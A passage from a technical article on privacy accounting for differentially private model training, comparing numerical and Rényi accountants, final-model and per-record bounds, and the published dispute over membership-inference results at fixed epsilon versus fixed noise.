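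*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports bounds from both a numerical accountant and a Rényi accountant for its training runs on 6,988 prompts. One run used 50 steps, with the noise set to σ = 1.002 so that the numerical accountant gave ε = 1.000. The Rényi accountant gives 1.463 for the same run. For another run, with σ = 0.519 and 100 steps, the bounds are 8.000 and 9.702. The paper attributes almost the whole gap to the Rényi accountant's final conversion to ε. Reaching ε = 1 under the Rényi accountant would have required more noise, and the model would have revealed less.

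Mixing accountants can also distort comparisons between training methods. If one team reports a bound of 1.46 from a Rényi accountant and another reports 1.2 from a numerical one, the second model looks more private, though the first may well be more private. *Tight Accounting in the Shuffle Model of Differential Privacy* (2021) warns that inaccurate formulas can lead to misleading conclusions about privacy. Its numerical bounds were up to ten times lower than Rényi bounds for the systems it studies, which randomise each person's data and then shuffle the reports.

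### Random batches

In ordinary DP-SGD, Alice's record is in only some of the batches. After the attacker subtracts the other gradients and divides by the clipping limit, each step gives one number, x. Its distribution is

- without Alice: N(0, σ²)
- with Alice: (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²).

N(m, σ²) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. The distribution with Alice is a mixture. Usually her record is not in the batch and the number is pure noise, but with probability q her record is in the batch and the curve shifts by 1. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) studies this combination of sampling and noise. Numerical accountants for DP-SGD compose the same pair of distributions, with and without Alice, once per step.

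The privacy loss at x is

log(1 − q + q · e^((2x−1)/(2σ²))).

With q = 0.01 and σ = 4, an observation of x = 4 has a loss of 0.0024. If Alice's record were in every batch, the same observation would have a loss of 0.22, about ninety times as much.

The loss can never fall below log(1 − q), here −0.01, because a step that shows no sign of Alice may have left her out. It has no upper limit. Because of this asymmetry, adding a record and removing one give different values of ε. The accountant that produced the figures of 1.000 and 8.000 computes both and reports the larger.

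Abadi and colleagues' bounds of 9.34 and 1.26 were for this mechanism, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, after 100 epochs (10,000 steps). The higher one came from strong composition, a version of advanced composition. The table adds their results for 400 epochs and an estimate from the central limit theorem:

| Calculation | ε after 100 epochs | ε after 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong composition | 9.34 | 24.22 |
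| Moments accountant (2016) | 1.26 | 2.55 |
| Central-limit estimate | 0.94 | 2.03 |

The estimate treats the whole run as two bell curves whose distance, in standard deviations, is

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

This gives 0.254 for 100 epochs and 0.508 for 400. The approximation is much safer here than in Gopi and colleagues' example because σ is five times larger. Correcting for the skew that remains after so many steps raises ε by less than 0.01, so a current numerical accountant should return nearly the same values.

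In the 2016 figures, strong composition overstated ε by a factor of about ten, and the moments accountant, which replaced it, still overstated it by about a third for the 100-epoch run. At a 1% false positive rate, the best attack on that run has a true positive rate of about 1.9%.

All these figures assume that each record enters each batch independently. According to Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, most implementations shuffle the data but report the ε for independent sampling. That ε is calculated correctly for a different mechanism, so it may not be an upper bound on the model's privacy loss.

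Calculating ε for the wrong sampling method can produce a large error. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) gives settings for which ε is about 1 with independent sampling but over 10 with fixed-size batches drawn without replacement. If a model was trained with fixed-size batches, correcting its reported ε from 1 to over 10 would not make it any less private.

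### Why tightening has a floor

An upper bound cannot fall below the exact worst-case ε, and for DP-SGD with independent sampling, a simple dataset shows what that value is. Suppose every record except Alice's has a gradient of zero, and hers always has the maximum length and the same direction. A model whose error is a linear function of its weights behaves this way because its gradients stay constant during training.

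An observer of every step then sees exactly the pair of distributions above, with independent randomness at each step. No valid accountant can return an ε lower than the one for that pair, because the definition of differential privacy covers this dataset and this observer. A numerical accountant computes that ε up to rounding error, so audits with freely chosen datasets can come close to its bound.

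For the 100-step run, no correct upper bound that covers the same observer and all datasets can be below 1.99. Someone may find a faster or simpler way to calculate that figure, but a smaller one, such as 1.5, would have to apply to an observer who sees less or only to particular data.

Gopi and colleagues compute both upper and lower bounds on ε, even where no exact formula exists. The lower bound shows how far any future accountant could reduce ε for the same pair of distributions, and the user can bring the two bounds closer by choosing a finer grid.

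Ertan and van Dijk derive a floor that needs no computer. They consider one epoch of M steps in which shuffling puts each record in at most one batch. If σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), then the distance κ between the trade-off curve and the line for blind guessing is at least

κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)),

and any ε that anyone reports for that training must satisfy

ε ≥ ln((1 + κ√2 − 2δ) / (1 − κ√2)).

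With 10,000 steps, the threshold for σ is 0.23, and below it ε is at least about 0.98 at a negligible δ. This limit is loose. Ertan and van Dijk note that standard accountants give ε values far above 10 for realistic runs of many epochs with so little noise. The limit is useful because it also applies to accountants nobody has written yet. Ertan and van Dijk also prove a similar limit for independent sampling, up to a constant factor.

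The floor depends on σ, so adding noise lowers it. Van Dijk and Ertan's other paper covers the case where σ is large enough for a useful guarantee. In its setup, each record goes into exactly one randomly chosen batch per epoch. For one epoch with σ = 1, about 1.14 million steps and 11.4 million records, they prove that no attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than one percentage point.

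### When the accountant decides how long to train

An accountant usually runs before or after training, but it can also run during it. *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning* (2019) describes training that tracks the cumulative privacy loss and, if necessary, stops before the total exceeds a limit. Abadi and colleagues published a program of this kind, which gets the current ε and δ from the accountant after every step and continues only if they are within the limit.

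The accountant is then part of the mechanism, as in the query system that Taylor and colleagues studied. Under Abadi and colleagues' settings, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and a limit of ε = 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant stops training after 100 epochs. By the central-limit estimate, a numerical accountant would allow about 170. The longer run produces a different model, and the best attack on it has a true positive rate of about 2.3% at a 1% false positive rate, up from 1.9% for the 100-epoch model. With strong composition, training would have ended well before 100 epochs and revealed less.

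Some of Abadi and colleagues' accuracy results depend on their accountant. When they tested the effect of batch size, noise and other settings on a set of handwritten digits, they trained each model until the next step would have raised the computed ε above 2, so a tighter accountant would have allowed more training for every model.

The stopping point in these examples depends only on the settings, so the developer could compute it in advance and get the same model. The accounting becomes harder if someone uses the partly trained model to decide how much noise to add or how long to continue. Abadi and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of steps and the privacy parameters ahead of time. For the general case, they distinguish between a *privacy filter*, which enforces a limit chosen beforehand, and a *privacy odometer*, which keeps a running total. A program that uses the wrong one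 can report an ε that does not hold.

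## Bounds for an observer who sees less, and for particular data

Any correct bound for the hospital's 100-step run must be at least 1.99 if it covers all datasets and an observer who sees every step. Some published bounds for similar training are lower because they cover fewer tests or fewer datasets. One kind applies only to an observer who sees just the finished model (the final-model or hidden-state setting). Another applies only to one dataset, or to one record in it. Ertan and van Dijk likewise attribute the lower bound they proved to the assumed worst-case attacker, not to DP-SGD itself.

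### How later steps hide earlier ones

Most organisations release only the last model. An observer who sees only that model can run fewer tests, so the exact ε can only fall or stay the same.

Hiding the intermediate models does not change ε in the 100-step run if Alice's gradient is identical at every step. The best attack on the full sequence needs only the average of the 100 noisy sums, which the attacker can calculate from the final model. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) note in *The Last Iterate Advantage* that hiding the intermediate models never improves the worst-case ε when every step uses all the records. Proving a lower ε therefore requires an assumption about the loss function, which training is designed to minimise.

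Suppose the hospital adds a common penalty on large weights, which shrinks every weight by 10% at each step. Alice's contribution to the first step then fades to 0.003% of its original size by the last, while each later step adds fresh noise. In the final model, her total contribution is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … ≈ 10,

and the noise has a standard deviation of

20 × √(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) ≈ 45.9.

The bell curves with and without Alice are then 0.22 standard deviations apart instead of 0.5, which gives ε = 0.80 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a 1% false positive rate, the best attack on the final model has a true positive rate of 1.7%. An attacker with all the intermediate models can undo the shrinkage and still reach 3.4%, with ε = 1.99. After 1,000 steps, that attacker would reach 23%, but one with only the final model would still be at 1.7%.

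Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, proved a general result of this kind for losses that are *strongly convex*, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola, and *smooth*, meaning that nearby weights have similar gradients. They bound the Rényi divergence between the model trained with Alice's record and the model trained without it. A step that uses her record adds at most a fixed amount to the bound. A step that doesn't use it divides the bound by a number above 1, because both models go through the same update and receive fresh noise. Since these reductions are proportional to the bound, it levels off however long training continues.

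Ye and Shokri guarantee a lower figure than standard accounting only after 1/(λη) + n/b epochs, where η is the learning rate, λ is a lower bound on the curvature, n is the number of records and b is the batch size. In their numerical example, with 50 records in batches of two, that is 75 epochs. They suggest that little is lost by using standard accounting when training finishes quickly. Their practical example is logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex and a limit on the size of the inputs to make it smooth.

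Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, need only ordinary convexity, which allows the loss to be flat or straight in places. In exchange, they require the weights to stay within a region of diameter D. Their proof divides training into an early part and a final stretch of K steps:

1. However different the two datasets made the early steps, the two models are at most D apart when the final stretch begins.
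2. During the final stretch, Alice's record can still affect the updates. Standard accounting bounds the cost by about αL²K/(n²σ²), where α is the Rényi order, L is the largest possible gradient and σ is the noise in the averaged gradient.
3. The noise in the same K steps also has to hide the initial gap of D. Convexity ensures that an update on the same data never widens the gap (if the learning rate is small enough), so the noise can hide a little of it at every step. This costs about αD²/(η²σ²K).

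A longer stretch raises the second cost and lowers the third. They are equal at K = Dn/(Lη), and the result is

ε_α ≲ (αL²/(n²σ²)) · min{T, Dn/(Lη)},

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The bound grows with the number of steps T, as in standard accounting, and then stops. Altschuler and Talwar also prove that it is tight up to a constant factor for a large range of settings, so the levelling-off is a fact about the final model.

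The threshold can come late. With D = 1, L = 1, η = 0.1 and batches of 100, the formula gives around 1,000 epochs. Under strong convexity the threshold comes much earlier, because the number of steps needed to reach it grows only with log n instead of in proportion to n.

### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so an update can push two models further apart even when both use the same data. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, describe this effect with a factor c, the most by which one update can multiply the distance between two models. For a small enough learning rate η, c is below 1 if the loss is strongly convex and equal to 1 if it is only convex. For a smooth non-convex loss, c can be as high as 1 + ηM, where M measures how quickly the gradient changes. When c is above 1, small differences from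 early in training can grow faster than the noise hides them.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss function for which the final model reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. The best attack on the full sequence of models adds up the privacy losses of the individual steps, so the model's single weight only needs to store that running total. The weight keeps the total, multiplied by 1,000, in its higher digits and the newest noisy observation in its lower ones.

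Take σ = 1 and q = 0.1, and suppose the weight is 241.3. The next update goes as follows:

1. Round the weight to the nearest 10. This gives 240, so the stored total is 0.24 and the newest observation is 1.3.
2. Compute the privacy loss at 1.3, which is log(0.9 + 0.1 · e^0.8) ≈ 0.12.
3. Add 120 to the weight and subtract 1.3. The weight is now 360, and the old observation is gone from the lower digits.
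4. Add the new noise, plus 1 if the target record is in the batch. This is the next observation.

Clipping would normally prevent an update as large as 120. Annamalai avoids this limit by using a dataset of ten billion identical records, each of which contributes a tiny share. After training, the attacker applies the same decoding again to recover the total.

In 10,000 training runs per setting, half with the target record and half without, attacks on the final weight matched the standard bound at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10. So no theorem can lower the bound for every loss just because the intermediate models are secret. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses people use for neural networks preserve early information in this way.

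Several theorems give bounds that level off for non-convex losses, but their assumptions exclude this construction. Its rounding makes the gradient jump, because weights of 244.9 and 245.1 are almost equal but decode to different totals. Chien and Li require a bounded region and a Hölder continuous gradient, a condition weaker than smoothness that limits how much the gradient can change between nearby points. Their bound levels off later and at a higher value than in the convex case. They don't claim that neural networks meet the gradient condition in general.

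*Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* (Kong and Ribero, 2024) covers a common way of training, clipping the gradients and going through the batches in a fixed order. It assumes smooth losses and small steps. If the weights stay in a region of diameter D, the bound doesn't depend on the number of steps and is at least αD²/σ², where σ is now the noise added to the weights themselves. Without such a region, the bound grows with each pass through the data. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) also proves a constant bound for smooth non-convex losses in a bounded region. Both constant bounds grow with the square of the diameter, while the convex bound grows only in proportion to the diameter.

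The bound grows with the square of D/σ. For a region 10 units across and noise of 0.01 per step, αD²/σ² is a million times α, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The bound holds for any number of steps, but standard accounting would give a far lower one for most real runs.

### The linear heuristic

Steinke and colleagues give up on a proof for neural networks and propose an estimate instead. They calculate the exact ε for an observer of the final model as if every record's loss were linear, so that its gradient never changed. Alice's record then enters some number of batches, each time pushing the model by the same amount in the same direction, and the attacker has to distinguish

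- with Alice: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, Tσ²)
- without Alice: N(0, Tσ²).

The number of batches that include her record follows a Binomial(T, q) distribution. They chose this case because existing attacks on final models work best when the planted record's gradient stays constant and is unrelated to the other records' gradients.

For Abadi and colleagues' 100-epoch run, the heuristic gives an ε of about 0.93, compared with 0.94 for an observer who sees every step. The gap is much larger when batches are small and there is little noise, because that observer can then pick out the few steps that used Alice's record. In the final model, those steps are mixed with the noise from all the others.

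Steinke and colleagues compared the two figures for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and for Gemma 2, a language model from Google, fine-tuned on a set of conversations:

| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 |
| Image classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 |
| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 |
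| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 |

The models in each group performed about equally well. The last Gemma model is far less private than the first by the standard figure, but equally private by the heuristic. Audits of the final models also found little difference within each group, with lower bounds of 1.6 to 1.8 for the image classifiers and 2.0 to 2.1 for Gemma 2. Steinke and colleagues therefore question the usual advice to train with very large batches.

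The heuristic can underestimate leakage, so it is not an upper bound. They show three ways this can happen, the mildest of which involves a penalty on large weights. With T = 3, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the heuristic gives 2.222, but a penalty that halves the weight at each step raises the exact ε to 2.274. The penalty shrinks both the noise and the trace of the record, and here it shrinks the noise slightly more. In the settings they tested, this kind of error was at most about 3% when they used the highest heuristic value over all shorter runs.

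The other two counterexamples remove almost all the benefit of secrecy. In one, an artificial penalty moves each weight's value into the next position at every step and multiplies it by a large constant, so the final model contains a readable trace of each step. In the other, a specially designed model stores its own history without any penalty, and maliciously chosen records protect that history from the noise. An audit of this second model's final state reached the standard bound.

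Steinke and colleagues consider such cases too contrived to occur in realistic training. That seems right for an ordinary model on ordinary data, but differential privacy is supposed to hold for strange data too, and a future attack might exceed the heuristic's estimate even on an ordinary model. The heuristic is therefore better evidence of what current attacks can do than of how much privacy a patient can rely on.

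### Keeping the intermediate models secret

A final-model bound is lower because it excludes observers who have seen an intermediate model. Suppose the hospital with the 10% penalty has always kept its intermediate models on its own servers, and it now reports an ε of 0.80 instead of 1.99. The best attack still has a true positive rate of 1.7% for an outsider and 3.4% for an employee who can open the saved models, but the new ε does not cover that employee.

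Keeping the intermediate models secret does protect patients. If the hospital had planned to publish them and decides not to, outsiders can no longer run the attack with a 3.4% true positive rate, only the one with a 1.7% rate. Modi and colleagues point out that the trainer can often enforce this secrecy by not publishing checkpoints (the saved intermediate models). If the hospital publishes them anyway but calculates ε as if it hadn't, the attack still has a true positive rate of 3.4%, and the ε of 0.80 does not hold for anyone who downloads them.

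The hospital could also use the new calculation to reduce the noise. It can lower σ from 20 to 8.7, which returns ε for outsiders to 1.99. The outsider's true positive rate then doubles to 3.4%, and the employee's rises from 3.4% to 12%. Kong and Ribero give noise reduction as a purpose of final-model accounting, because it makes the model more accurate at the same ε.

### Bounds for one record

Short gradients, like secrecy, may make a model reveal less about Alice than the standard bound allows. The bound assumes that her clipped gradient has the maximum length at every step, but her gradient is usually short once the model predicts her record well.

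In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) calculate *per-instance* bounds, which compare a particular dataset with the same dataset plus one particular record. Such a bound still covers every test, including those that use the intermediate models. It doesn't cover other datasets, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can change the training data, for instance by planting records that make Alice's gradient longer.

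DP-SGD adds up the gradients in a batch, so including Alice's record changes the sum by exactly her own clipped gradient. If that has length Δ, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the sum, then for whole-number orders α the bound for one step is

ε_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σₖ (α choose k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k e^(Δ²(k²−k)/(2s²)),

where k runs from 0 to α. Replacing Δ with the clipping limit gives the standard bound. If every step uses all the records, the formula reduces to αΔ²/(2s²), and a gradient a tenth as long has a hundredth of the divergence. In the hospital's original 100-step run, without the penalty, a patient whose gradient has length 0.1 at every step has a personal ε of 0.16 instead of 1.99. The best attack on that patient has a true positive rate of 1.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

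The similarity between gradients that the paper's title refers to matters for a different update, which divides the sum of the gradients by the actual number of records in the batch. Suppose a batch has 100 records, all with the same gradient of length 1. Adding Alice's record, which has the same gradient, changes the length of the sum from 100 to 101 but leaves the average unchanged, so the attacker sees no difference. More generally, if most batches produce nearly the same average with or without Alice's record, the resulting models are hard to tell apart.

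Thudi and colleagues account for this by comparing the updates from many possible batches. For the averaging update, their bounds for one step in the middle or at the end of training on CIFAR-10 were less than a tenth of the standard ones. Larger batches lowered them further, because the averages of large batches vary less. Developers don't use this update because its standard bound is so loose. A batch may contain only one or two records, and then a single record can move the average a long way.

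Bounding the privacy loss of a whole run is harder than bounding that of one step, because Alice's gradient depends on the current model, which is random. Standard composition allows for the worst model that training could reach at each step, even if it is very unlikely. Thudi and colleagues' composition theorem instead averages over the models that training reaches, with a parameter p that sets how much extra weight the bad ones get. At p = 2, the Rényi order roughly doubles with each step further back in training, which makes the bound useless for a long run. They set p to three times the number of steps, which keeps the order below twice its original value but brings the average closer to the worst case.

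They estimated these averages by training repeatedly, ten times for their main results on handwritten digits, so the personal bounds are statistical estimates, unlike a standard accountant's bound. For some records, the personal bound was less than a tenth of the standard one. Most of the improvement came late in training, and in the first few steps the new method gave higher bounds than the standard one. Records that the model classified correctly had lower bounds on average than misclassified records.

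A low bound for most patients therefore doesn't protect the unusual ones, whose gradients may stay large throughout training. Calculating the bound doesn't lower anyone's exposure either. The patient with a personal ε of 0.16 faced an attack with a true positive rate of 1.1% before anyone calculated that ε, and the hospital's other patients may face an attack with a rate of 3.4%.

### Why a personal bound can reveal data

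Like the realised privacy loss, a personal bound depends on the records, so publishing it can reveal something about them. Suppose a hospital announces the highest personal ε among its patients, which is 1.9 with Alice, whose condition is rare, but would be 0.5 without her. Anyone who knows enough about the other patients to calculate that 0.5 can tell from the announcement that Alice is in the data, however much noise was added in training the model.

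Thudi and colleagues distinguish two uses of these figures. If the hospital calculates them for its own information and releases only the model, the model's original guarantee still holds. If it uses them to change the training, for example by removing the patients with the highest personal bounds and training again, the guarantee may fail. Whether Bob's record stays in could then depend on whether Alice's was included originally, so adding one patient may change the training data by more than one record. To keep a guarantee for all patients, the hospital would have to limit how much one patient can change the personal bounds and how much those bounds can change the training.

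## Attack experiments at fixed epsilon and at fixed noise

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained models to the same ε under four accounting methods, and their attacks worked best on the models with the tightest accounting. Erlingsson and colleagues at Google replied that those models leaked more because they had less noise, not because their accounting was tighter.

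### Models with the same ε

Jayaraman and Evans trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records from 100 types of customer. They trained each model on 10,000 records, with batches of 200 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For each target ε, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, they set the noise by basic composition (which they call naïve), advanced composition, zCDP or a Rényi accountant. They trained every model five times.

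Jayaraman and Evans then gave an attacker the 10,000 training records mixed with 10,000 others, and tested two membership attacks. The more effective one, devised by Samuel Yeom and colleagues in 2018, guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below the model's average training error. The other trains five imitation models to learn how confident a model tends to be about its own training records. Jayaraman and Evans measured leakage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so blind guessing scores zero.

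They also counted how many members the first attack exposed when they set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. These are their results for logistic regression on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the accuracy lost relative to a model without differential privacy, then the number of members exposed:

| Accounting method | Target ε = 1 | Target ε = 10 | Target ε = 100 | Target ε = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
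| Basic composition | 93%, 0 | 90%, 0 | 48%, 152 | 10%, 328 |
| Advanced composition | 93%, 0 | 87%, 0 | 53%, 138 | 29%, 256 |
| zCDP | 88%, 0 | 47%, 137 | 8%, 362 | 0%, 487 |
| Rényi | 51%, 122 | 9%, 329 | 0%, 456 | 0%, 516 |

At ε = 10, the model with Rényi accounting was nearly as accurate as one without differential privacy and exposed 329 members, while the model with basic composition had learned almost nothing and exposed none. According to the abstract, privacy cannot be gained without losing accuracy, and "relaxed definitions" of differential privacy, which need less noise, "also increase the measured privacy leakage".

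The results in the table also suggest that exposure depends on the amount of noise rather than on ε alone. Rényi accounting at ε = 10 and basic composition at ε = 500 gave nearly the same accuracy loss (9% and 10%) and exposed nearly the same number of members (329 and 328). The match was looser for the neural network on CIFAR-100, where the same two settings lost 53% and 54% of the accuracy but exposed 108 and 58 members.

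### The same models sorted by noise

A tighter accountant requires less noise for the same ε, so each column of that table compares models trained with very different amounts of noise. At ε = 10, the noise multiplier is about 57 under basic composition and 1.06 under the Rényi accountant.

Erlingsson and colleagues sorted the results by accuracy loss, a rough stand-in for noise. The next table sorts them by the noise multiplier. The multipliers for Rényi accounting come from the reply. The others follow from the standard formulas, assuming that Jayaraman and Evans counted each of 100 epochs as one step, as a remark in their paper suggests.

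| Noise multiplier | Accountant | Target ε | Accuracy loss | Members exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | zCDP | 100 | 8% | 362 |
| 1.06 | Rényi | 10 | 9% | 329 |
| 1.14 | Basic | 500 | 10% | 328 |
| 5.7 | zCDP | 10 | 47% | 137 |
| 5.7 | Basic | 100 | 48% | 152 |
| 7.0 | Rényi | 1 | 51% | 122 |
| 8.5 | Advanced | 100 | 53% | 138 |
| 10.5 | zCDP | 5 | 62% | 45 |
| 11.4 | Basic | 50 | 65% | 16 |
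| 12.5 | Advanced | 50 | 64% | 73 |
| 13.8 | Rényi | 0.5 | 68% | 27 |

Accuracy falls almost steadily as the noise increases, regardless of which accountant was used to set it. The number of exposed members also falls, but less smoothly. The model with a noise multiplier of 11.4 exposed 16 members, while the model with a slightly higher multiplier of 12.5 exposed 73. The count is evidently imprecise, and the difference between 108 and 58 for the neural network may also reflect this imprecision.

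Erlingsson and colleagues also trained new logistic regression models on Purchase-100 and calculated three bounds for each level of noise. Accuracy here is a percentage of what a model without differential privacy achieves:

| Noise multiplier | ε, basic | ε, advanced | ε, Rényi | Attack's TPR at 5% FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 4.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| 13.76 | 51.2 | 4.23 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 7.0% |
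| 6.99 | 125 | 12.3 | 1 | 5.6% | 14% |
| 1.06 | 8,421 | 37,722 | 10 | 7.8% | 71% |
| 0.44 | 44,770 | 350 million | 100 | 8.9% | 92% |

At a noise multiplier of 6.99, the three accountants give epsilon bounds of 125, 12.3 and 1 for models on which the attack has a true positive rate of 5.6%. The first two bounds allow a true positive rate of nearly 100%, and the third allows at most 13.6%.

Each row has only one attack rate because the three bounds describe the same models. The table therefore illustrates the proof that re-analysis cannot change leakage, but no attack rate in it could have contradicted that proof. The earlier results are closer to a test because Jayaraman and Evans trained separate models for each accountant. Those models leaked similar amounts when trained with similar noise.

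Erlingsson and colleagues left zCDP out of their own runs. They argue that, for training with Gaussian noise, it amounts to the same analysis as Rényi differential privacy. The zCDP bounds in the original experiment were higher only because they were calculated without accounting for the protection that random batches provide.

### Why advanced composition did worse at low noise

Advanced composition should give tighter bounds than basic composition, and it does in the first three rows of the reply's table. In the last two rows its bounds are far looser, reaching 350 million where basic composition gives 44,770.

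The cause is the second term of the advanced composition formula, kε₀(e^ε₀ − 1), which bounds the mean of the total privacy loss over k steps. If no step can have a loss above ε₀, the total can't exceed kε₀, and neither can its mean. But when ε₀ is above ln 2, or about 0.69, e^ε₀ − 1 is greater than 1, so the bound on the mean is higher than the maximum possible total.

With 10,000 records, batches of 200 and 100 epochs, training takes 5,000 steps. At a multiplier of 1.06, the basic bound of 8,421 works out at ε₀ = 1.68 per step. The second term is then

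5,000 × 1.68 × (e^1.68 − 1) ≈ 37,000,

which is nearly all of the 37,722 in the table. At a multiplier of 0.44, ε₀ is about 9, and the factor e^ε₀ − 1 is over 7,000.

The formulas for basic and advanced composition cross at a lower total ε when there are fewer steps. For 100 steps they cross at about 42, which fits Jayaraman and Evans' finding that advanced composition needed more noise than basic composition at ε = 100 and above. Both formulas give valid upper bounds, so a developer can report the lower one.

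In the fixed-ε experiment, the looser formula also gave more protection, because it required more noise. At a target ε of 1,000, the CIFAR-100 logistic regression models exposed 301 members with advanced composition, the looser formula here, and 413 with basic composition.

### How the paper changed

Jayaraman and Evans changed their explanation of their results over several versions of the paper. In an early draft, *When Relaxations Go Bad* (2019), they wrote that the newer definitions bound the expected privacy loss instead of the worst case, and so might leave some individuals exposed.

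Rényi differential privacy averages over the random outputs of training, not over people, so strong protection for one person cannot make up for weak protection for another. Converting it to (ε, δ) gives the same kind of guarantee as basic composition.

The version in the conference proceedings no longer makes this argument and states that the newer analyses bound the worst-case loss except with probability δ. In the acknowledgements, Jayaraman and Evans thank Úlfar Erlingsson for pointing out "key misunderstandings" in an early version, and his co-authors Ilya Mironov and Shuang Song for helping to validate the work. But the abstract still presents the increase in leakage as the main finding.

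Jayaraman and Evans posted four versions of their paper online between 24 February and 12 August 2019, and the reply discusses the third, from June. In the fourth, posted two days before the conference began, they write that the variants are only techniques for analysing a mechanism and do not affect the noise, "which is all the actual privacy depends on". They also explain that by the leakage of Rényi differential privacy they mean the leakage of a model whose noise was set with it.

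The main finding in the revised abstract is the "huge gap" between the privacy loss that any of the analyses can rule out and the loss that attacks can measure. The revision still warns that, at the same ε, tighter analysis brings greater risk because developers add less noise, and Erlingsson and colleagues agree. On their conference poster, Jayaraman and Evans accurately limit the claim about higher leakage to "a fixed privacy budget".

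The revised paper doesn't cite the reply or give it as a reason for the changes. It adds an acknowledgement of Brendan McMahan, one of the inventors of DP-SGD for deep networks, for suggestions on clarity. The original abstract is still on Jayaraman and Evans' web page for the paper, so a reader who starts there sees the older conclusion.

Even that abstract was not strictly wrong, since it mentioned the reduction in noise, but it was misleading because it presented the definitions, rather than the lower noise, as the cause. A hospital that read it might have avoided Rényi accounting to protect its patients, when it only needed to keep the noise high and report the tighter bound.

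### From attack success to a lower bound on ε

Erlingsson and colleagues also used their attack results to bound ε from below, as an audit does. Their conversion uses only the attacker's advantage γ, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

1. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so FPR ≥ e^(−ε)(TPR − δ).
2. Subtracting FPR from TPR gives γ ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · TPR + δe^(−ε).
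3. Since TPR is at most 1, γ ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε).
4. Rearranging gives ε ≥ ln((1 − δ)/(1 − γ)).

For the model with the least noise, the attack had a true positive rate of 8.9% and a false positive rate of 5%, so γ is 0.039 and the formula gives ε ≥ 0.04. (Erlingsson and colleagues report 0.05.) The Rényi upper bound for the same model is 100.

Most of that enormous gap on the lower side comes from step 3, which replaces a true positive rate of 8.9% with 100%. Keeping both rates and rearranging step 1 instead gives

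ε ≥ ln((0.089 − 0.00001)/0.05) ≈ 0.58.

This is more than ten times the lower bound in the reply, and both come from the same attack on the same model. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved a tighter limit on an attacker's advantage that takes the false positive rate into account. At the observed rate of 5%, it gives the same 0.58. If only the advantage is known, their limit gives a weaker result because it must allow for every possible false positive rate.

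They also note that the older limit, γ ≤ e^ε − 1, which Jayaraman and Evans had plotted in 2019, is not valid when δ is above zero. Even with δ = 0, it exceeds 1 for any ε above 0.69 and so rules out nothing. The table applies each conversion to the same attack, ignoring the tiny δ:

| Conversion | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| Older limit, γ ≤ e^ε − 1 | 0.038 |
| Reply's formula | 0.040 |
| Tightest limit that uses only γ | 0.078 |
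| Both error rates | 0.58 |

The advantage alone is a poor guide to ε because the same difference between true and false positive rates implies a larger ε when the false positive rate is low. A true positive rate of 8.9% at a false positive rate of 5% requires an ε of at least 0.58, while 53.9% at 50% requires only 0.08. An attack with a true positive rate of 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1% would require at least 3.7.

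The lower bound, like the upper bound, depends on the calculation, so its increase from 0.04 to 0.58 does not mean that the model became less private.

The figure of 0.58 also needs a correction for chance. A 95% confidence calculation with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members lowers it to about 0.43, assuming all the guesses are independent. Guesses about records in the same model are not fully independent, so the proper correction could be larger. Elsewhere in the reply, the true positive rate for the same ε and accuracy is 8.1%, which would give 0.48 before any correction.

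At a multiplier of 6.99, the attack's rates of 5.6% and 5% imply an ε of at least 0.11. But the difference between the rates is only about twice the sampling error of a single run, and the same correction for chance leaves no positive lower bound. The attack therefore provides very little evidence about whether the exact ε of those models is close to 1.

Erlingsson and colleagues raise two further problems. First, an attack can succeed without any leakage if members and non-members come from different sources. In their example, every training image starts with a 0 pixel and every test image with a 1 pixel, so an attacker can separate the two groups without consulting the model. Second, choosing the attack's threshold after seeing which one works best makes the lower bound less rigorous. They accept this because their attacks were simple and the bounds were loose anyway.

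### How strong the attacks were

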